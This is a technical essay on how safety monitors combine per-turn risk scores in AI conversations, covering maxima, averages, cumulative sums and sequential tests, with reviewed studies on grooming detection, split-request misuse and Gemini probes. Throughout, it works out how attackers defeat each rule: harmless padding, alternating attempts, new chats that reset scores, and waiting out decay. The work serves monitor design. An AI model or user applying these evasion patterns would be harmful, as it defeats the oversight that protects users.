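A service can depend less on single messages, without predicting the future, by acting only when several recent turns look risky. For example, it could flag a conversation when at least two of the last three turns score 0.5 or more. This rule catches the persistent attacker at turn 2 and the escalating attacker at turn 6, and lets the novelist through, but it misses the one-time attacker and the split request. It gets four of the six conversations right, which is the best any fixed rule based only on these scores can do. The maximum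 rule with a threshold of 0.5 also gets four right, but it catches the one-time attacker and stops the novelist.

Requiring two warnings greatly reduces false alarms if the classifier's errors on different messages are independent. The table applies both rules to harmless conversations of 50 messages, again with an average false positive rate of 0.1% per message. In the last column, all the false alarms fall on the 2% of users whose topics trigger the classifier.

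| Rule | Independent false alarms | False alarms concentrated in 2% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Any one message | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Two of the last three | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Concentration lowers the false alarm rate for the first rule and raises it about fortyfold for the second. The second rule won't flag a crime writer for one violent scene, but it may flag one who spends an afternoon on a violent chapter. It still raises fewer false alarms than the first rule in this example, but the gap is much smaller than in the figures that assume independence.

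Researchers have tested a rule of this kind on online grooming, in which an adult builds a relationship with a child in order to abuse them sexually. In *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) used a classifier that checks the latest 50 messages for signs of grooming each time a new message arrives. The system raises an alarm when the number of positive results in the last ten checks passes a threshold, which the researchers call skepticism and set to 5 in their main tests. It never declares a chat safe while messages are still arriving, because a predator could otherwise evade it by starting with a long, harmless conversation.

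The ten results are far from independent. Ten consecutive windows of 50 messages share 41 messages, so one very suspicious message can affect all of them. The rule is better at filtering out brief fluctuations in the classifier's output than at confirming that suspicious behaviour has happened more than once.

Raising the skepticism level made a larger share of the alarms correct, but the system caught fewer grooming chats and took longer to catch them. The score that Vogt and colleagues used to combine accuracy and speed hardly changed between levels 3 and 7 for two of their three classifiers, so within that range the choice depends on which error matters more. At level 5, the median alarm came after 18, 44 or 54 messages, depending on the classifier. The grooming chats averaged about 2,000 messages.

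An, Ryu and colleagues retested the rule on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 harmless ones in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025). The best version of the rule caught all 69 grooming chats, but it also flagged about 250 harmless ones (2%), so only 21.5% of its alarms were in grooming chats. Fewer still, 4.7%, came at a message that annotators had marked as risky. Most of the alarms in grooming chats came at harmless-looking moments, such as small talk.

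How bad that is depends on what the alarm is for. An early warning helps a child in contact with a predator, no matter what triggered it. But a moderator who opens the chat and finds only small talk has little reason to act.

An and colleagues' own system learns when to stop a conversation. Training rewards it for raising an alarm at a risky message, with a larger reward for an earlier alarm, and penalizes it for raising one at a harmless message. It caught 68 of the 69 grooming chats, and 54.8% of its alarms were in grooming chats, so about 56 were false alarms. By the stricter standard, 47.5% of its alarms were correct. It was somewhat slower than the older rule, with a speed score of 0.57 compared with 0.69. A score of 1 would mean an alarm at the first message.

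An and colleagues also tested the maximum rule in this study. They trained another classifier to judge individual messages in context and raised an alarm at the first one it considered risky. When they trained it by treating every message in a grooming chat as risky, it flagged more than half of the harmless chats. When they used labels for individual messages, it flagged about 0.3% of the harmless chats and still caught all 69 grooming chats. Judged only on which chats it flagged, this version beat both the several-warnings rule and the system that learned when to stop, so better labels made more difference than a more cautious aggregation rule.

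Differences in chat length make all these results look better than they should. In An and colleagues' test, the grooming chats averaged 2,050 messages, while the harmless ones were short excerpts averaging 36. A detector that flagged 0.2% of messages at random would flag 98% of chats with 2,050 messages but only 7% of those with 36. Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no complete harmless chats to test on. Researchers would need to test these detectors on harmless chats with thousands of messages to learn how many ordinary friendships they would flag.

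## Averaging, with equal or recent-weighted turns

Under the maximum rule, one high score is enough to flag a conversation, so every extra message adds another chance of a false alarm. An average counts every turn, so a single odd message matters less, but harmless messages can cancel out harmful ones.

### Two kinds of average

Write sₜ for the score of turn t. The plain mean after n turns is

Aₙ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

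which gives every turn the same weight. The exponential moving average gives recent turns more. It starts from a value E₀, here 0, and after each turn the service computes

Eₜ = a·sₜ + (1 − a)·Eₜ₋₁,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The newest score has weight a, and a score from k turns ago has weight a(1 − a)ᵏ. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a score's weight to halve:

h = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − a).

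The half-life is one turn with a = 0.5, about three turns with a = 0.2, and between six and seven turns with a = 0.1.

The table shows both averages, with a = 0.5, for the six example conversations. The "highest" columns give the largest value each average reaches at any turn, because a system that checks after every turn acts the first time the average crosses the threshold.

| Conversation | Final mean | Highest mean | Final moving average | Highest moving average |
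|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Split request | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Novelist | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| One-time attacker | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Persistent attacker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Escalating attacker | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a threshold of 0.7, neither average flags anyone, so each gets only the ordinary chat and the novelist right. If the service judges finished conversations, lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the persistent and escalating attackers under either average without flagging the novelist. Either average then gets four out of six right, the most possible with these scores.

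If the system checks the score after every turn, a threshold of 0.3 would stop the novelist at turn 3. The mean then needs a threshold of about 0.34, and the moving average about 0.46, to classify the same four conversations correctly. Both margins are small, and the mean's depends on when the high score occurs. If the novelist had opened with the train scene, the mean would have been 0.8 after one turn, while the moving average would have reached only 0.4. The moving average is lower because it starts from 0, which has the same effect as a long harmless history that the user never had. A smaller a gives that starting value more weight, and with a = 0.1 the persistent attacker raises the moving average to only 0.23 in six turns.

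Unlike the mean, the moving average can also distinguish a conversation that is getting worse from one that is calming down. If the escalating attacker's scores came in reverse order, it would end at 0.19 instead of 0.50. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for rating dialogue quality, avoids a plain mean for this reason, since the mean is too harsh on conversations that improve and too lenient on those that deteriorate. The method's weights grow exponentially towards the latest turn, as in the moving average, but always add up to 1, so it needs no starting value. It separately estimates how fast the scores are rising or falling.

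### When an average answers the right question

An average describes how a conversation went as a whole, which is sometimes what matters. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing conversational AI, by default gives a dialogue the score of its worst turn, so that a single failure shows in the result. Researchers who care more about typical performance can choose another method.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) provides some evidence for averaging. A language model scored each exchange between a user and a chatbot separately, using a rubric for safety in mental health. The average of these scores closely tracked the score for the full conversation, which makes sense if a chatbot behaves much the same way throughout. This result is weaker support for averaging in a search for rare attacks, because two measures can agree closely over a collection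 and still differ on the few conversations in which one reply did all the harm.

A system can also average some of its evidence and leave the rest alone. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, predicts what each proposed action would lead to and gives it two scores, one for immediate hazard and one for risk that builds up over many steps. It smooths only the second, which is sensitive to weak early signs and therefore noisy. That seems right, since fifty harmless steps shouldn't lower the immediate hazard score of an action that would delete a company's database.

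### How harmless turns dilute the evidence

Suppose the persistent attacker adds 18 harmless turns that score 0.1 each. The mean of the whole conversation falls from 0.50 to

(6 × 0.5 + 18 × 0.1) / 24 = 0.20.

This is slightly below the novelist's 0.22, so a reviewer who ranked finished conversations by their mean would look at the novelist before the user who had tried six times to talk the model out of its rules.

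In a live system, the timing of the harmless turns matters. If the attacker opens with an attempt, the mean is 0.5 after that turn, and later small talk comes too late to prevent a flag. An attacker who knows this will send the small talk first. After 18 turns at 0.1, six attempts at 0.5 raise the mean only from 0.1 to 0.2.

A harmless opening hardly affects the moving average with a = 0.5, which reaches 0.49 by the sixth attempt with or without the 18 turns of small talk. But two harmless turns afterwards reduce it from 0.49 to 0.20, as far as 18 reduce the mean. An attacker who alternates attempts at 0.5 with harmless messages at 0.1 never gets the moving average above 0.37. The novelist's single scene took it to 0.44, so no threshold on this average can catch the alternating attacker without also stopping the novelist.

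### The ceiling on any average

Corll objects to averages on more general grounds: no weighted average can exceed the highest turn score. The proof is short. Let M be the highest score, let the weights wᵢ be zero or more, and let W be their sum, which must be positive. Every sᵢ is at most M, so

(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / W ≤ (w₁M + … + wₙM) / W = M.

If every turn has the same score s, the average is s, however long the conversation lasts. The bound also applies to a moving average that starts from 0, because the starting value acts as one more score of 0.

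At the same threshold, an average therefore never flags a conversation that the maximum rule misses. Averaging at the single-turn threshold thus misses every case of accumulated risk as Mishra and colleagues define it.

Corll tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attacks, with weights that rose evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. In five of the nine, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, yet the conversations scored only 0.3 to 0.5. All five got through because the threshold was 0.7. Corll concludes that weighted averages are fundamentally unsuitable for judging risk over several turns.

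The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because Corll compares the average only with 0.7, and a service could set a lower threshold for the average than for a single turn. Few harmless users may average 0.5 over a whole conversation, even if many send one message that scores 0.5. In Corll's scheme, a message that matches no pattern scores 0, so most ordinary conversations should average close to 0. A threshold of 0.45 would catch the attacks that scored 0.5 but miss those that scored 0.3. How much lower the threshold could go depends on how many harmless conversations would also exceed it.

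Corll also writes that a conversation with a score of 0.5 on every turn gets the same result as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation. The formula gives a different answer. For four turns that score 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, the weights are 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2, and the weighted average is

(0.5 × 2) / 6 ≈ 0.17.

Four turns that each score 0.5 average 0.5. A conversation with a single suspicious turn at 0.5 has a lower average, unless that turn is the entire conversation. The maximum is 0.5 in both cases, so here the average is better at distinguishing persistence from an isolated remark.

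An average doesn't show how much evidence there is. Two turns at 0.5 have the same mean as two hundred. Suppose that one harmless turn in ten scores 0.5, the others score 0, and the scores are independent. A harmless user then has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring 0.5 on two turns out of two, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of scoring it on six out of six. The six turns are far stronger evidence, but the mean is 0.5 in both cases. The difference is smaller for users like the crime writer, whose false alarms cluster together. A service could lower the threshold as the conversation gets longer, but it would have to count the turns, and the rule would then come close to adding up how far each score lies above normal.

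### Should old evidence fade?

The half-life determines how long a suspicion lasts. One reason to let it fade is that people change the subject, calm down or finish the violent chapter. Suppose the novelist chats harmlessly for a while, then asks for three violent scenes in a row, each scoring 0.8. The moving average rises from 0.1 to 0.71, just past the original threshold, and one harmless turn brings it back to 0.41. If the service restricts the conversation only while the average is above the threshold, the restriction ends after that turn, whereas under the maximum rule it would last for the rest of the conversation.

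Fading old evidence matters even more for records that cover months. Someone who sends 20 messages a day sends 7,300 a year. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.9%. A permanent record of single flags would mark nearly every heavy user. Fewer people would be marked if false alarms were correlated, but a service would still have little reason to suspect someone because of an old flag alone.

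Attackers can exploit fading because they can choose the pace. If evidence fades with each turn, a script can lower the score within seconds by sending harmless messages. If evidence fades with time instead, the attacker has to wait, but a suspicion with a half-life of one week falls to about 5% of its original strength after 30 days. Someone planning an attack over several months can easily wait that long.

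Part of Mishra and colleagues' system tracks what the assistant has revealed about people and organisations. For very long sessions, they recommend letting old disclosures fade exponentially, so that the score reflects recent exposure. They acknowledge that an adversary can mix in harmless turns or keep the fading score below the level that triggers a response. A more basic problem is that old disclosures remain useful to the user. If the assistant reveals a person's employer at turn 3 and their daily schedule at turn 40, the user has both, and knowing the employer is as useful as it was at turn 3. To limit this problem, the system can follow another of their recommendations and keep the highest-risk entities as well as the recently mentioned ones when the record gets too large.

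Giving older messages less weight suits evidence about a state that can pass, such as anger, but it works very badly for evidence about what a user has already obtained. Evidence of an attempt to manipulate the model falls somewhere in between, since the person may have been briefly curious or may be waiting to try again.

A service can combine averages that cover different spans of the conversation. *DreamGuard* uses an exponential moving average to detect weak but persistent evidence, and a plain mean over a recent window to detect brief increases that older scores would otherwise hide. With a window of three turns, the highest window mean is 0.33 for the novelist and 0.50 for both the persistent and the escalating attacker. This gap between the novelist and the attackers is wider than with either average in the table above, but after three harmless turns the window no longer includes any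 earlier scores.

### When a new chat wipes the record

If a service keeps its scores only within a conversation, a user can erase them as often as they like by opening a new chat. The moving average returns to 0 and the maximum is lost. A persistent attacker who opens a new chat after every second attempt would keep the moving average from rising above 0.38. The service can prevent this only by keeping some record across chats, usually under the user's account.

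In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested two such records against users who split dangerous questions into innocent-looking parts. The first was a rolling window of the user's latest queries, always fewer than 100. It worked well when about half of the queries were harmful, but failed when the attacker sent many harmless ones, which pushed the earlier evidence out of the window.

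For the second record, a classifier scored every query, and the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, regardless of age. Another model then read these and labelled the user harmful or harmless. Brown and colleagues measured the results by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful user above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). With Llama-3-70B as the reader, this record raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the task, the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Adding more harmless queries still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier tested. When the harmful parts hardly look suspicious, some harmless queries will score just as high if there are enough of them.

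Another option is to record what the user has obtained. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, had experts list the components needed for certain kinds of attack. After each session, a model adds any of these that the assistant supplied to a permanent list for that user. The system flags the user once the list contains a set share of the components for any one attack. Repeated requests add nothing to the list, and harmless sessions leave it unchanged, whereas they would lower an average.

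Isak and Dressman compared this list with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. The permanent list caught 75.0%, and about 95% of its alarms were correct. A detector that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions.

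They argue that averaging suits this problem poorly because innocent activity dilutes the rare suspicious output. Their experiment doesn't test that directly, since none of the three detectors computes an average. Mixing in harmless sessions didn't reduce any detector's accuracy much, but adding copies of a suspicious session did more harm. With 25 copies in the history, the 20-message detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out other evidence. The permanent list's recall fell from 73% to 66%. A permanent list could also flag innocent users, a risk the study doesn't measure. Over several years, an ordinary web developer may well ask for a login form, code for sending email and help with hosting, which are also components of a phishing attack.

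*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three amounts of memory on 26 attacks spread over several sessions, using the same language model as the judge throughout. In a second version of the test, another model reworded the sessions that had looked suspicious on their own. The last column covers 14 harmless cases designed to resemble such attacks.

| What the judge sees | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
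|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The first row partly reflects how Azarafrooz made the test, because the model kept rewording until that same single-session judge flagged nothing or the attempts ran out. Comparing the other two rows is more informative. The full log easily fit in the model's context window, yet the judge did better with a selection of 50 messages. Dropping most of the history seems to help, provided the system chooses what to drop by importance rather than age. The test had only 26 attacks and 14 lookalikes, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

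All three studies assume that the service can link sessions to the same person. An attacker with several accounts still starts with no history on each one.

As a compromise between a permanent record and none, OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's safety notes from earlier conversations for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on how long earlier context should count. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the updates improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how many unsafe responses remain. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. So far, the work covers only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI says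 it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

### Averages and maxima in Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind has compared averages with maxima directly, although it combined scores for tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of turns. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. The probe computes a value for each token and must then combine these values into a single score for the input. The researchers tried several ways of doing so:

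- **Mean:** every token has equal weight.
- **Moving average:** the exponential moving average with a = 0.5 and a start at 0, after which the probe takes the highest value reached. Anthropic researchers had proposed this earlier.
- **Attention:** a weighted average in which the weights depend on the content. The probe learns during training which tokens deserve more weight.
- **Maximum:** several scorers each take their highest value over all tokens, and the probe adds these up.
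- **Maximum of rolling means:** the probe takes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and then the highest of these.

The test included very long inputs, mostly computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the attacks had a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. The test also included artificial conversations that started out harmless or ambiguous and became openly malicious and, for comparison, harmless conversations about cybersecurity that developed in a similar way. The maximum appears twice in the table because the researchers also applied it to a probe they had trained with attention.

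| Method | Long inputs: harmless flagged | Long inputs: attacks missed | Conversations: harmless flagged | Conversations: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Maximum, trained with attention | 44.0% | 0.0% | 70.5% | 2.7% |
| Maximum, trained with maximum | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% |
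| Maximum of rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |

The mean missed nearly every attack in a long input because the harmless tokens diluted the request. A request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of an input of 900,000. Attention reduced the problem considerably in conversations but only slightly in long inputs. Even if each harmless token gets very little weight, hundreds of thousands of them together can outweigh the request.

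The clearest comparisons are between probes with the same training. The mean and the moving average use the same trained probe, and so do attention and the first version of the maximum. In both pairs, replacing an average over the whole input with a method based on peaks led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. The choice of threshold explains part of this. Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on short inputs, and a longer input has more chances to produce a high peak, just as a longer conversation does under the maximum rule. A higher threshold would have given the moving average fewer false alarms and more misses, so the table doesn't prove that the moving average is worse than the mean at separating attacks from harmless inputs.

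The maximum of rolling means did well because it combines averaging with taking a maximum. Averaging over ten tokens smooths out isolated errors, and taking the highest average prevents the rest of the input from diluting a harmful request. Across all the tests, its weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for the mean and 8.6% for the moving average. In this measure, a false alarm on ordinary traffic has ten times the weight of a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments, and their findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini.

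An average over the whole input can also succeed if it learns the right weights. When the researchers trained the attention probe on long inputs as well, it missed 1.3% of the attacks in long inputs and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, though training cost 22 times as much. This is further evidence against rejecting weighted averages in general. The ceiling applies to this probe's weights too, but they can ignore a harmless passage based on its content, whereas the weights in a moving average depend only on how long ago something appeared.

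Averaging can dilute a few important scores among many unimportant ones in the same way for tokens and turns, but the scale is very different. One harmful turn among six still gets a sixth of the weight in an equal average. A half-life of one token spans part of a phrase, while a half-life of one turn can span a change of subject. Neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same request, so averaging ten of them is safe, but ten neighbouring turns may contain one harmful request and nine harmless ones.

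Token scores and turn scores also differ in how much context they reflect. When a model processes a token, its activations already reflect the text before it, so a probe's score for a late token can take the earlier conversation into account. A classifier that scores each turn alone lacks that context, and a better average can't restore it. The conversation columns are therefore the more relevant half of the table for judging turns, but they rest on less data. Every false positive rate for conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 harmless ones. If so, the mean flagged five of them and the moving average flagged 46, a difference too large to be chance. Attention flagged two, and the difference between that and the mean could easily be chance.

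## Adding up weak evidence

The average score is the same whether a conversation has two turns at 0.5 or two hundred. Adding up the evidence separates these cases, because each suspicious turn raises the total. The designer then has to decide how much each turn should add, and how much a harmless-looking turn should subtract. Probability theory gives a way to calculate both amounts, but the simplest calculation assumes that the turns are independent.

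### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, here the chance that a conversation is an attack divided by the chance that it isn't. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio L, which is how often the signal appears in attacks divided by how often it appears in harmless conversations:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

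Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier picks up six independent signals, each three times as likely in an attack as in other conversations. The odds of an attack rise from 1/9,999 to 729/9,999 (multiplying by 3⁶), which is a probability of 6.8%. One signal would raise the probability to only 0.03%, and nine would raise it to 66%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signal adds log L to the total, which is the theoretical justification for adding up scores. But turns without the signal are evidence too, and they must subtract from the total. If the signal appears in 30% of an attacker's turns and 10% of a harmless user's, a turn with it has a ratio of 3, and a turn without it has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Eighteen turns of small talk would reduce the attacker's combined ratio from 729 to about 8.

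The statistician Abraham Wald turned this calculation into a decision rule in the 1940s, for quality control in factories. His sequential probability ratio test multiplies the ratios as they arrive and compares the product Λ with two limits:

- If Λ ≥ A, the system flags the conversation.
- If Λ ≤ B, it declares the conversation harmless and stops checking.
- Otherwise it waits for the next turn.

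The designer sets the upper limit A to about (1 − β)/α and the lower limit B to about β/(1 − α) to get a false positive rate of α per conversation and miss a share β of the attacks. With α = 1% and β = 10%, A is 90 and B is about 0.1. In the example above, five signals in a row reach the upper limit, and ten turns without a signal reach the lower limit.

If the likelihood ratios are correct, the chance that a harmless conversation ever reaches the upper limit A is at most 1/A, however long it lasts. With A = 100, the false positive rate stays at or below 1% whether the conversation has 10 turns or 10,000. Under the maximum rule, the rate keeps growing as the conversation gets longer. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) calls such "anytime-valid" guarantees a natural fit for language models, which people prompt repeatedly.

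The lower limit is a bad idea when users may be hostile, because an attacker could send ten harmless messages and then continue unchecked. A service can leave out the lower limit without losing the guarantee on false alarms. But the harmless messages would still help the attacker, because they make Λ small before the attack begins.

### When six signals are really one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, both among attackers and among harmless users. Suppose instead that the signal is technical vocabulary that comes with the user's job. If 30% of attackers and 10% of harmless users have such a job and use the vocabulary in every message, the five signals after the first add no evidence. The combined ratio is still 3, and the probability of an attack is 0.03% instead of 6.8%.

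Assuming independence can even move suspicion in the wrong direction. Suppose attackers produce the signal independently in 30% of their turns, but 1% of harmless users are professionals who produce it in every turn. At least 1% of harmless users then show six signals out of six, compared with 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, of attackers. The pattern is about 14 times as common among harmless users, so it should lower suspicion, but a system that assumed independence would raise it 729-fold.

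Signals cluster in real data. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for risk factors for psychological harm in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. After a reply with a given risk factor, the next reply was more likely to have the same one than the overall rate would predict, and different risk factors tended to appear in the same reply. This doesn't prove that adding them up would cause errors. If some conversations are dangerous and others aren't, risk factors will cluster in the dangerous ones, and a detector depends on that. Adding them up causes errors when they also cluster within the harmless conversations, which a service has to check separately.

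The full version of Bayes' rule can handle dependence between scores. The ratio for each turn compares how likely the new score is in an attack with how likely it is in a harmless conversation, given all the earlier scores. A fourth message full of chemical terms is unsurprising from anyone who has already sent three, so its ratio is close to 1. Xie suggests the same approach for monitoring AI systems, where an alarm should respond to a change in how each score depends on the earlier ones.

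Estimating these ratios takes many labelled conversations, which few services have. A simpler remedy is to count each kind of signal only once. Another is to set the threshold by running the rule on complete harmless conversations, which already contain the clusters. That gives the right false positive rate, but the threshold may have to be so high that the rule misses many attacks.

### Page's cumulative sum

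The statistician E. S. Page proposed a related method in 1954 for noticing when a process that has been running normally starts to go wrong. Applied to turn scores, it starts from S₀ = 0 and computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

after each turn. The constant k is the score a turn can have without adding to the suspicion. Higher scores push the sum up and lower ones pull it down, but never below zero. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) uses the same formula to track instability in conversations with language models. There, k is a recovery rate, by analogy with the way damage builds up in a material under repeated stress.

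The table shows the sum for the six example conversations with k = 0.3.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, split request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novelist, one-time attacker | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Persistent attacker | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Escalating attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

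With an alarm at 0.7, the rule flags the persistent attacker at turn 4 but not the novelist. The escalating attacker reaches only 0.6 by the end of the conversation, although a seventh turn scoring 0.4 or more would have set off the alarm. With the alarm at 0.6, the rule flags both attackers and still does not flag the novelist, which makes four correct out of six. The margin is thin, because even at 0.7 a second violent scene within the next two turns would set off the alarm for the novelist.

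The floor at zero prevents users from building up credit. Without it, 18 opening turns of small talk at 0.1 would take the sum to −3.6, and the alarm wouldn't go off until the persistent attacker's 22nd attempt. With the floor, it goes off on the fourth, just as it would have without the small talk.

An attacker can still avoid the alarm by putting small talk between attempts. While the sum is above zero, it grows only if the scores average more than k, so if the attacker alternates between messages that score 0.5 and 0.1, the sum never exceeds 0.2. If the attacker makes two attempts for every harmless message, the sum reaches the alarm threshold at turn 8.

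Harmless users also trigger the alarm if they talk for long enough. If each of a user's turns independently has a 10% chance of scoring 0.5 and otherwise scores 0, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.5% within 50 turns and 2% within 200. But a toxicologist who scores 0.5 on every turn triggers the alarm at turn 4, just as the persistent attacker does.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Page's method on attacks against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before each reply, a classifier reads the model's internal state and estimates a risk r between 0 and 1. The system adds up the log-odds, log(r/(1 − r)), instead of r. This brings it close to Wald's test, because the log-odds from a well-calibrated classifier equal the log of the likelihood ratio plus a constant, which k can absorb. When the sum nears the alarm level, the system also simulates attack-like and harmless continuations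 and may raise the alarm early.

On the main test set, the full system caught 88.7% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 7.9% per conversation. Without the cumulative sum, it caught 93.8%, with a false positive rate of 13.8%. The version without the sum also raised alarms earlier, on average 1.49 turns before the model gave a harmful reply, compared with 1.11 for the full system. Adding up evidence therefore reduced false alarms, but made the detector miss more attacks and raise alarms later. Yan and colleagues don't compare the two versions at the same false positive rate, so a higher threshold on single turns might have had much the same effect.

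Three features of the study may make the method look better than it would be in use. First, Yan and colleagues set k to the average for harmless conversations, so rises and falls in the sum would cancel out if the floor didn't limit the falls. Because it does, the sum would tend to creep upwards in a long harmless chat. The test conversations averaged about five turns, which is too short for this to matter much. Second, each risk estimate draws on the whole conversation so far, so adding the estimates counts early evidence more than once. Third, a language model wrote the harmless conversations, and the researchers replaced any in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn, which removes people like the novelist from the test.

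Adding up scores is most useful when an attacker's turns score higher than normal but below the threshold for a single turn. If the scores stay in the normal range, there is nothing to add up. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found that a cumulative-sum monitor raised no alarm during most of the successful attacks that split a goal into harmless-looking turns. If single turns already score high, the sum is redundant. *HRGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard against relationship manipulation that can act on either a turn score or a cumulative score. Using only one gave nearly the same results as using both, because the attackers' individual turns scored well above the limit.

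### Treating scores as probabilities

Another way to combine scores is to treat each one as the probability that the turn makes the conversation harmful. If the turns are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

Cₙ = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ).

Statisticians call this a noisy-OR. Like the maximum, the combined score can never fall. With a threshold of 0.7, the rule flags the persistent attacker at turn 2, the novelist and the one-time attacker at turn 3, and the escalating attacker at turn 5. The ordinary chat and the split request both score 0.47 after six turns, so the rule gets four of the six conversations right. But if the ordinary chat continues in the same way, its score reaches 0.72 at turn 12, and the system flags someone who has only asked about spreadsheets.

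This happens because the formula treats a score of 0.1 as a 10% chance of harm. If one message in ten were harmful, most conversations of 12 messages would contain a harmful one. The service could first convert the scores into realistic probabilities, but then weak evidence would hardly add up. If a score of 0.5 meant a 1% chance of harm, the persistent attacker's combined probability of harm would be only 5.9% after six attempts.

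The formula also assumes that each turn can cause the harm by itself. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) defends this assumption for medicine, where a disease can produce a symptom without help from any other disease. The assumption fits the one-time attacker reasonably well, since one answer would be enough to do the damage, but not the split request, where each answer is harmless without the others. When two conditions cause a disease only in combination, *Counterfactual diagnosis* treats the combination as a single risk factor. To do the same for a split request, a system would have to read the questions and recognise which ones belong together.

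### Corll's peak-plus-accumulation formula

Corll designed a formula for firewalls that sit between an application and a language model and have to decide within microseconds, without asking another model. The firewall searches each message for suspicious phrases in several categories. Attempts to give the model a new role have a weight of 0.5, for example, and false claims of authority have a weight of 0.3. The turn score is the sum of the weights of all matching categories, up to a maximum of 1. The score for the conversation is then

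highest turn score + ρ × (share of turns with a match) + δ × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses,

again up to a maximum of 1. By default, ρ = 0.45 and δ = 0.15, and the δ term is zero if nothing matches. The firewall adds a bonus of 0.2 if the last three or more scores rise each time, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It blocks the request at 0.7. Corll gives three worked examples:

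| Turn scores | Highest score | Persistence | Variety | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.4125 | Allowed |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two categories) | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.875 | Blocked |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (one category) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | Blocked |

Despite its name, the formula accumulates hardly anything, because the persistence term depends on the share of turns that match, not on their number. Two matching turns out of two give the same 0.95 as twenty out of twenty. The term is itself an average, so harmless turns dilute it. If the persistent attacker opens with eight harmless messages and varies the wording enough to avoid the repetition bonus, the score after six attempts is 0.5 + 0.45 × 6/14 ≈ 0.69, and the firewall lets everything through. Page's sum would catch this attacker at the fourth attempt. The same weakness shows up in Corll's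 results, where 15 of the 54 missed attacks had harmless openings that lowered the share. The other 39 used only phrases with a weight of 0.3.

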